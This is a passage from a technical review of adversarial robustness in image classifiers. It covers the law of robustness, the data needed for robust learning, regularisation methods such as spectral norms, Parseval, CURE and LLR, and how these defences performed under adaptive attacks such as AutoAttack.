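Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on real images and narrowed the layer before the final scores. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so they can exploit weaknesses other than overlap between classes. The group claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is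 necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that these image tests measure correlations with the final layer's class directions and do not identify the features in earlier layers.

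## How large a network, and how much data, does a smooth classifier need?

If superposition makes networks fragile, a robust network must be larger to store the same features. A theorem about parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, also implies that robust networks must be larger, regardless of how they store features.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that learns from n examples. Each input is a list of d numbers, scaled to a length of about 1, and each label is a number between −1 and 1. Part of the label is noise with variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. If the model's mean squared error on the training examples is σ² − γ or less, for some positive γ, it has memorised some of the noise. The law of robustness says that, with high probability, every such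 model has a Lipschitz constant of at least

L ≥ (γ/σ) √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters. But when p ≈ n, the law implies that L is at least √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. A model cannot avoid this requirement by shrinking its scores, because it must match labels of a fixed size.

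The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. It means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average:

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant, equal to 1 for Gaussian inputs. Inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube also qualify, as do mixtures of such distributions. The labels must be noisy, since otherwise the family of models might contain a smooth function that fits them perfectly. Finally, the parameters may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and d, and the output must change smoothly with them.

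### Why small smooth models cannot fit noise

The proof starts with one function, fixed before the data are drawn. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and the function's average is zero or below. To fit an example labelled +1, the function must be at least 1 above its average. For Gaussian inputs with d = 3,072 and L = 10, the probability of this is at most 2 exp(−15.36), less than one in two million. The function must do this for every example labelled +1, or about 25,000 of 50,000 examples. If its average is above zero, the same argument applies to the examples labelled −1. Leaving out constants, the probability that the function fits all the data is at most exp(−nd/L²).

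By a union bound, the probability that at least one of N functions fits the data is at most N times the bound for a single function. A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L². A network with p parameters stored as 32-bit numbers can represent at most 2³²ᵖ functions, so log N is at most about 22p. So p must be at least of order nd/L², which is the law of robustness rearranged.

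Real-valued parameters allow infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke choose a finite grid of parameter settings, fine enough that every model behaves almost like one on the grid. The grid is finite only if the parameters are bounded. To include models that fit the data only approximately, they show that a model with an error below the noise level must correlate with the noise, which a nearly constant function can hardly do.

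The constants greatly affect the actual numbers. In the example above, nd/L² is 1.5 million, but the argument rules out only networks with fewer than about 16,500 parameters of 32 bits each.

Apart from such factors, the law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so a smooth bump of the right height at each training input can fit the labels. This takes n(d + 1) parameters and keeps L bounded. But the function is zero at any point further than 1 from every training input, so it doesn't help predict the labels of most new inputs.

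### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to real images in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. With an effective dimension d between 15 and 150 and MNIST's n = 60,000 training images, nd is between about 10⁶ and 10⁷.

Bubeck and Sellke compare this estimate with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The estimate is much closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but the jump came at a fifth of the estimated minimum. The comparison is also inexact because the law concerns training error and ℓ2 changes, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. It is also unclear what counts as label noise in MNIST. Bubeck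 and Sellke suggest the couple of per cent of test images that good ordinary models get wrong.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" applies its law to ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. If the effective dimension is roughly 100 times smaller than 200,000, which is the paper's guess, the law requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ at the time, so the paper raises the possibility that they were too small.

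This conclusion depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would make nd only 5.6 × 10⁸, within the range of existing networks' parameter counts. They warn that such estimates may not be the right ones to use in the law, because data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions. Researchers have since built Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters, which makes the size explanation easier to test.

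### The two-layer conjecture

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) proposed that fitting n random labels with k hidden units requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), however large the weights are. Each unit has about d weights, so p ≈ kd and the formula agrees with the later law. One unit for every d examples is enough to memorise the labels, but a smooth fit takes about one unit per example. They proved the conjecture when n is close to d, as well as a weaker version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a bound based on the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

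Bubeck and Sellke's theorem left the case of unbounded weights open. Unbounded parameters are difficult to handle because a single real number can hold any amount of information. To show this, Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which selects one of 2^(2^d) functions built into the network. For up to 2^d/100 random labels, some setting of the parameter fits at least three quarters of them, with a Lipschitz constant of order at most d^1.5. With only one parameter (p = 1), the law would require a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with d. The example relies on a contrived activation function that Bubeck and Sellke cannot describe explicitly.

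Such tricks fail for two-layer ReLU networks. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, where the slope suddenly changes. If the function's Lipschitz constant is L, the slope in any direction stays between −L and L, so it can change by at most 2L at a kink. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel, because most points on one surface lie on no other. One can therefore rewrite the network so that every kink has a bounded coefficient, even if the original weights were huge, and then count functions as before.

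No one yet knows whether the logarithmic factor is necessary. The conjecture also remains unproved for most networks with smooth activations, whose functions have no kinks to bound.

### Data and classifiers outside the theorem

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. This is smaller than the original law's bound by a factor of √d. It does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters, but it does not show that one exists either. Wu and colleagues note that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. That is 20 parameters per image, which would also satisfy the original law if the effective dimension were 20.

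They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. As the number of examples in a bounded space grows, some end up close together with different noisy labels, and the function has to be steep between them. The bound hardly matters for images, though, because with 14 million examples, n^(1/d) is 1.5 for an effective dimension of 40 and closer to 1 for higher dimensions.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the original law to distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The √(nd/p) rate still holds as long as p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger models, the guaranteed bound falls to around n√d/p, which no longer rules out smooth fits once p reaches about n√d, well below the original law's threshold of nd.

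Another problem with applying the law to classifiers is that the Lipschitz constant L depends on the scale of the scores. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) use the average input margin instead. They prove that if a classifier from a finite family has a training error below the lowest true error in the family, its average margin is at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. When p ≈ n, this is of order 1/√d, or about 0.018 for inputs of norm 1 with the dimension of CIFAR-10 images. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger margins.

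Depth also affects the bounds. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) limits the size of the weights rather than their number, and its lower bound on L falls exponentially as layers are added. Depth has a much weaker effect in Bubeck and Sellke's result. With D layers, their bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), and the dependence on D nearly disappears if the layer-product bound stays moderate.

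### Why size is not enough

The law gives the minimum size a network needs, but larger networks can still be fragile. Bombari and colleagues (2023), according to Peter, proved that in their setting random-feature models, which train only the last layer on top of random hidden units, are not robust at any size. Another kind of model in the same work met the law once p reached about nd. Smoothness therefore depends on a network's design and training as well as its size.

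Training a huge network and then pruning it doesn't avoid the law either. If the pruned network has s nonzero weights, the law applies with s in place of p, up to a logarithmic factor in the original size. Stopping training before the model starts to memorise noise avoids the law, because the theorem only covers models that fit the data below the noise level. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had already found that early stopping helps adversarial training.

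The law also says nothing about accuracy under attack on new inputs, a gap that Bubeck and Sellke call a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two through a simple inequality. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the output by at most Lε, so if the ordinary training error is E,

training error under attack ≤ (√E + Lε)².

On new data, the error under attack is at least σ², since no model can predict the noise. If E = 0.01, Lε = 0.1 and σ² = 0.09, the error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training data and at least 0.09 on new data. A model that memorises noise smoothly will look more robust on the training data than it is on new data.

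They use this gap to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order as Wu and colleagues' bound. When they consider only functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. But it doesn't involve the number of parameters, so it can't be used to determine how large a network must be to withstand attacks on new images.

### Robust learning can need far more data

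Schmidt and colleagues (2018) gave an early example of a task where robustness takes more data than accuracy. The inputs come from Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, and a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning one that resists ℓ∞ changes of size ε takes at least about ε²√d/log d examples.

A robust classifier can need exponentially more training data than one that is only accurate. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs inputs with d − 1 coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of signs, and the last coordinate encodes that label as +δ or −δ, where δ is tiny. A classifier that reads only the sign of the last coordinate is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, and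 each training example gives the label of only one of the 2^(d−1) patterns.

In 23 dimensions, 50,000 examples are far too few to learn a robust classifier. The first 22 coordinates have about 4.2 million possible patterns, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner has to guess the rest, and its average robust accuracy over all possible rules is at most 50.6%. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier does exist here, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

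CIFAR-10 seems to share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variance, a standard network correctly classified over 99% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. When they combined the first 16 components with those after the 512th, standard accuracy was 86%, but certified robust accuracy was 35%.

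One experiment measured the effect of data directly by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 while keeping the total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). More computation on the same images helped much less.

The networks were already large enough to fit the training set. One correctly classified nearly all the training images with certificates at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that network capacity is not currently the main limit on performance, although training on far more data would probably require larger networks.

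One of the tested architectures reached 61.7% certified robust accuracy when trained for robustness, and 93.2% ordinary accuracy when trained with a different loss. If each doubling of the training data added five points, raising certified robust accuracy to 90% would take nearly six more doublings, or about 2.5 million training images. The number of images needed is probably higher, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

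Several groups, including Altstidl and colleagues (2023), have improved robust classifiers by adding CIFAR-10-style images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy kept rising as they added generated images to the original 50,000.

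## How can training reduce sensitivity or enlarge the margin?

A large network with plenty of training data can be smooth, but the usual loss does not favour a smooth classifier over a steep one. Researchers have added terms to the loss, or adjusted the weights during training, so that the scores change more slowly with the input or the decision boundary moves away from the training images. The methods below encourage these effects but do not guarantee them.

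### Penalties on the weights

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising each layer's bound. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, did this by minimising

training loss + (λ/2) × Σ σ(W)², summed over the layers,

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their aim was better accuracy on new images, not resistance to attack. The penalty acts on the factors of the layer-product bound, so it lowers the bound for the whole network.

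Ordinary weight decay also lowers the spectral norm, but it penalises the squares of all the singular values. If a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the spectral penalty reduces only the 3, while weight decay shrinks all three by the same proportion, and the layer may lose useful information in directions where it was not especially sensitive.

Yoshida and Miyato used power iteration to estimate the largest singular value of the weight matrix W with little computation. The method repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose Wᵀ. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one round per step, starting from the previous step's vector, was accurate enough.

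One shortcut for convolutional layers is to arrange the filter weights in a matrix with one row per output channel and penalise that matrix's norm. This can badly underestimate the convolution's norm because it ignores the overlap between filter positions. For example, a single 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3 gives a row with norm 1, but convolving it with a uniformly grey image multiplies every value by 3, except near the edges.

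Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, push all the singular values of a layer towards 1. Their penalty is

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. It is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so that W preserves the length of every vector. (If W has more columns than rows, WWᵀ has to take the place of WᵀW.) Minimising this penalty fully after every training step would be slow, and could move the weights far from where the training step had put them. Cisse and colleagues therefore take a single small step:

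W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), so values above 1 fall and values below 1 rise. With β = 0.0003, their setting for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 falls by only 0.0018 per step. Even if nothing else changed it, it would take about 2,400 steps, or six passes through the training images in batches of 128, to reach 1.1.

Meanwhile, the main training steps keep changing the weights. If each step raises a layer's largest singular value by 0.0001, the two effects balance when that value is about 1.14. In a plain network with 20 such layers, the layer-product bound would be about 14 instead of 1. Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly clustered around 1 in their trained networks, but Luo and colleagues overstate the penalty's effect when they write that it ensures a spectral norm of at most 1. The final layer has only ordinary weight decay,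 so its norm can be larger still.

Parseval networks also divide the output of a convolution by a constant that accounts for the overlap between filter positions. An ordinary residual layer adds its input x to a computed value g(x), so it can double a change in x even if g has Lipschitz constant 1. A Parseval network instead uses a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), which doesn't enlarge the change. Parseval training adds negligible computation for convolutional layers because their filters are small. For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues updated a random 30% of the rows at a time, which takes less computation but makes rows perpendicular only to others in the same sample.

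Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, rescale the weights instead of adding a penalty. Each layer uses

W / max(1, σ(W)/cap),

so a matrix whose norm is below the cap stays as it is, and a larger one shrinks to the cap. They combined this with adversarial training, because networks that resist attacks on their training images often do much worse on new ones. They proved an upper bound on the error under attack on new images, and the bound grows with the layers' spectral norms. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although they used ReLU networks in some experiments.

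For convolutions, Farnia and colleagues run power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose, using the actual stride and padding, which avoids the error in the shortcut above. This adds a few convolutions per layer to each training step. The limit is still not exact, because power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, and dividing by an underestimate leaves the norm slightly above the cap. The cap also has to be tuned. Even a cap of 2 in each of eight layers allows a layer-product bound of 256.

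### Penalties at the training images

Weight penalties act on a bound that can be far above the network's actual slope. Another family of methods penalises the slope itself, but only at the training images. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the idea to a 1992 method by Drucker and LeCun called double backpropagation. It minimises

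loss + λ × ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels‖₂².

Double backpropagation is named for the two backward passes it requires. The first computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the second differentiates that result with respect to the weights.

A network can lower this penalty without becoming harder to fool. With two classes, the length of the loss gradient is (1 − p) times the slope of the score margin, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the margin is 1 and its slope is 10, then 1 − p is 0.27 and the loss gradient has length 2.7. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the decision boundary in place and raises the slope to 100, but 1 − p drops to 0.000045, so the loss gradient shrinks to 0.0045. Ross and Doshi-Velez also describe a variant that compares the network's output with equal probabilities for all classes. The gradient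 of this variant does not vanish as the network becomes more confident, but their main experiments used double backpropagation.

The Jacobian penalty avoids this problem by using the scores or other outputs directly. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel value, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries. Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass per class, which means a thousand for ImageNet, and training must then differentiate the result. Yoshida and Miyato consider this impractical. They describe a version by Gu and Rigazio that needs less computation and penalises the Jacobian of each layer separately, but point out that it reduces to weight decay if one ignores the activation functions.

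Only differences between scores affect the label, so Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, penalise the slopes of those differences. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average of

‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_m(x)‖₂²

over all training images x and all pairs of classes l and m, where f_l is the score of class l. Adding the same function to every score leaves the label, the cross-entropy loss and this penalty unchanged, but it can change the Jacobian penalty.

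They derived the penalty from a guarantee that uses local slopes, the same one that CLEVER estimates by sampling. Let c be the predicted class and j a rival. For any radius R, no change shorter than

min(R, (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / (steepest slope of f_c − f_j within R of x))

lets class j overtake class c. The proof follows the straight line from the original image to the altered one. Along this line, the gap between the two scores can shrink by at most the steepest slope times the distance travelled. To protect the label against every rival, one takes the smallest result over all j.

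The guaranteed distance cannot exceed R, but a larger R can take in steeper slopes, which reduce the guarantee. The best R balances these two effects. For example, suppose the gap is 1 and its slope within R of the image can reach 1 + 2R. The best R is then 0.5, where the slope is at most 2 and the guaranteed distance is 1/2 = 0.5.

Hein and Andriushchenko use a local Lipschitz constant because even a robust classifier may be steep between the classes. But their penalty measures slopes only at the training images, while the guarantee needs the steepest slope anywhere in the surrounding region. They computed an upper bound on that slope for networks with one hidden layer and note that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

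### Why a small gradient is not enough

The difference between the slope at an image and the slope nearby can be large even with a single input. Suppose that at a distance t from a training image, the score margin is

m(t) = 1 − 0.1t − (ν/2)t²,

where ν is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The label changes when m(t) reaches zero.

| Curvature ν | Slope at the image | Distance to the boundary predicted from that slope | Actual distance |
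|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 200 | −0.1 | 10 | 0.10 |

The squared-slope penalty is 0.01 in all three cases, even though the boundary is a hundred times closer in the last case than in the first.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, extended this reasoning to many inputs. They approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function and proved upper and lower bounds on the distance to the boundary, both of which shrink as the largest curvature grows. They also found that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced its curvature. To test whether low curvature itself makes a network robust, they designed a penalty called CURE:

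‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, z is a direction of length 1 and h is a step size. The penalty is small if the gradient stays nearly the same after a step of length h.

Penalising curvature in every direction would take a lot of computation, but only a few directions have high curvature. The gradient lies close to the most curved one. Their average cosine similarity was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. CURE therefore takes the direction z from the signs of the gradient. It needs two backward passes per training step, whereas strong adversarial training needs about ten.

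These results are compatible with the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Reducing the curvature does make a network more linear, but a linear function can be steep or shallow, and a network with a steep, nearly linear score is easy to fool. Lower curvature also makes the slope at an image a better guide to the slope nearby, so training can flatten the function across the whole neighbourhood and not just at one point.

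The step size matters because ReLU networks have kinks. Suppose the score margin is 1 up to a distance of 0.01 from the image and then falls with a slope of 100. The slope and curvature at the image are both zero, but the label changes at a distance of 0.02. A step of 0.005 stops short of the kink, while a step of 0.02 crosses it and shows the drop.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a step of h = 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and reported a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that step would change each value by only 0.03 brightness levels. If the scale were 0 to 1, the same step would change each value by the equivalent of about seven levels, close to the usual attack budget of eight, so the reported scale may be a mistake.

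Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches the whole region allowed to the attacker instead of taking one step. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define γ as the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss makes in that region:

γ = max over allowed δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

The change in the loss is the straight-line prediction plus an error of at most γ, so for every allowed δ,

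|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

They train on

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the change with the largest prediction error, and λ and μ are weights. The last term penalises slope, since a steep straight line has γ = 0. Qin and colleagues show that γ alone also limits the slope to some extent when the loss is cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so it can stay nearly straight around an uncertain prediction only if the scores change little. If p is the probability of the correct class, the predicted change is at most about √(2γ/p), or 0.15 for γ = 0.01 and p = 0.9. They kept the slope term because it helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

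LLR does not minimise a true upper bound on the loss under attack, because gradient steps may fail to find the largest prediction error and δ* may not be the direction of steepest slope. The search also adds computation, but it can be short. For ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, two steps were enough, and training took 7 hours on 128 Google TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 steps.

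### Enlarging the input margin

Training can aim to increase the distance to the decision boundary directly, instead of reducing the slope. For a linear classifier, this distance is exactly the gap between two scores divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. That norm is ℓ2 when the attacker's changes are measured in ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute differences between the weights when they are measured in ℓ∞.

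Elsayed and colleagues (2018) apply the same formula to deep networks, with gradients in place of weights. For an image of class y and a rival class j, the estimated margin is

d_j = (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖,

and the loss adds up max(0, target − d_j) over the rivals. An image contributes nothing once all its estimated margins reach the target. Multiplying every score by ten changes the numerator and denominator equally, so the network cannot lower this loss just by scaling up its scores. They also apply the formula to hidden layers, using gradients with respect to the layer's values. Differentiating the denominator requires second derivatives, as in double backpropagation.

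The estimate is only as accurate as the linear approximation. It gives a margin of 10 for all three curves in the table above, including the one whose boundary is 0.1 away. Training can increase the estimate by flattening the score at the image without moving the boundary.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues (2018), looks for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. For each correctly classified image, an attack searches for the shortest change δ* that reaches the boundary, and the loss is

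max(0, d_max − ‖δ*‖),

where d_max is the largest margin worth pursuing. Misclassified images get the ordinary cross-entropy loss. To enlarge the margin, training lowers the classification loss at the boundary point x + δ*, which moves that point to the correct side. MMA is thus a form of adversarial training in which each image has its own perturbation budget, and the budget grows as the boundary recedes. It costs at least as much as ordinary adversarial training because of the search. The attack may also miss the nearest boundary point, in which case the measured margin is too large.

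### Distance between features

A cheaper way to separate classes is to spread them apart in feature space, the space of values in a layer near the end of the network. Write φ(x) for the features of an image x. Pang and colleagues (2019) fix a centre μ for each class before training and minimise the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss,

½ ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖₂²,

where y is the correct class. The centres lie on a sphere, as far from each other as possible, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. Ten centres on a sphere of radius 10 are all 14.9 apart.

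Mustafa and colleagues (2019) let the network learn the centres. Their loss pulls each image's features towards the centre of its own class, pushes them away from the other centres, and pushes the centres apart. They add this loss to the cross-entropy loss at several layers. Neither method needs second derivatives or an attack during training.

With centres 14.9 apart, features that start exactly at the correct centre must move at least 7.45 before another centre becomes nearest. But an attacker changes pixels, not features. If the feature map φ has Lipschitz constant L_φ, a change δ to the image moves the features by at most L_φ‖δ‖₂, so the certified radius is

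7.45 / L_φ.

This is 7.45 if L_φ is 1, but only about 0.007 if L_φ is 1,000. The centre loss does not limit L_φ, because the loss depends only on where φ puts the training images.

Two feature maps can have the same centre loss but very different input margins. Suppose the input is a single number, with a class A training example at 0 and a class B example at 1, and the class centres in feature space are −10 and 10. The map φ(x) = 20x − 10 sends both examples exactly to their centres, and its decision boundary is at x = 0.5. A second map stays at −10 until x = 0.01, rises linearly to 10 at x = 0.03 and stays there. It also sends both examples to their centres, but its boundary is at x = 0.02, only 0.02 from the class A example. Both maps have zero centre loss, although the first has a Lipschitz constant of 20 and the second has one of 1,000.

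Moving the centres further apart does not solve this. If they are at −100 and 100, the second map can multiply its features by ten, which again gives zero loss and leaves the boundary at 0.02.

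## How did these defences fare against adaptive attacks?

Some of these training methods make networks harder to fool, while others only make standard attacks fail. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the same strong attacks on more than 50 published models. A network trained with local linearity regularisation (LLR) had 52.8% accuracy under these attacks, matching the figure originally reported. Two networks trained to spread their classes apart in feature space had less than 0.3% accuracy, compared with the 31% and 32% originally reported.

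### What an adaptive attack needs

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. As in double backpropagation, this gradient shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two classes have scores of 6 and 2. Multiplying every score by 50 widens the lead from 4 to 200 and shrinks 1 − p from about 0.018 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

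Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Scores of 10, 6 and 2 give a loss of −4/8 = −0.5, as do scores of 500, 300 and 100. The loss becomes positive when the predicted label changes.

A defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on the loss the attack uses. Atzmon and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network by sampling points on its decision boundary and moving the boundary away from the training images. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered the network's accuracy from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a similar attack using a version of the DLR loss lowered it to 41.2%.

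Tramèr and colleagues found a different problem in several published evaluations: even a perfect search for the highest loss could fail to produce a successful attack. For example, one defence rejects any input whose scores respond unusually to added noise. PGD makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, which makes the altered image easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Once they also accounted for the noise, their images always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them, whereas its designers had reported a 71% detection rate.

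An attack also needs enough steps. Pang and colleagues (2019) tested a group of networks with attacks of ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed perturbation, so an attack starting at the original image could reach the edge of the allowed region only if every step went in the same direction. They reported 30.4% accuracy at ε = 0.02, which Croce and Hein's attacks reduced to zero. Starting from several random points also helps, because different starting points lead to different adversarial examples.

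Finally, the evaluator has to check for gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- a one-step attack works better than one with many steps;
- an attack that uses no gradients works better than one that does;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

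Each sign means that the gradient attack missed adversarial examples it should have found. Verma and Swami (2019), for instance, reported nearly 40% accuracy for a combination of several networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. A chain of exponentials and logarithms had masked the gradients by making them numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed these operations, changed the loss and attacked each image from several starting points. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

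### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning by the user. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks that tend to fail on different defences:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of the standard attack that adjusts its own step size.
2. Auto-PGD on the DLR loss works even if large scores have flattened the cross-entropy loss. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
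3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It often succeeds when masking defeats PGD.
4. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses only the scores, so misleading gradients have no effect on it.

Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget to explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far. Over 43 models, Auto-PGD lowered the average measured accuracy by one or two percentage points compared with the best ordinary PGD. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered it by 5.5 points.

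An image counts as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeds, because each attack misses some images that another fools. Compared with the best attack on the same network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher, Square Attack up to 70, FAB up to 59 and the DLR attack up to 12.

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, so it is not adaptive in the strict sense. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. It can show that a defence is weak, but a defence that scores well may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found yet.

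### Claims that held and claims that collapsed

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for defences that penalise gradients or curvature, or enlarge margins. All results are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except those for Atzmon and colleagues' boundary sampling method, which use 0.031. The last column gives the points at which each method constrains the network during training.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Points constrained in training |
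|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% | Worst point found in the allowed region |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% | Attacked images |
| MMA | 84.4% | 47.2% | 41.4% | Nearest boundary point found |
| Boundary sampling | 81.3% | 43.2% | 40.2% | Points on the boundary |
| CURE, wide network | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% | One step from each image |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% | One step from each image |
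| Mustafa and colleagues' centre loss | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% | Training images |
| Jacobian training | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% | Training images |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss alone | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% | Training images |
| *Ordinary adversarial training, for comparison* | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% | Attacked images |

The three defences that collapsed constrain the network only at the training images. LLR, MMA, boundary sampling and CURE all take account of inputs further away, and none lost more than six percentage points. One would expect this if a network can be flat at an image and steep right next to it. The comparison is rough, though, because the networks differ in size and design.

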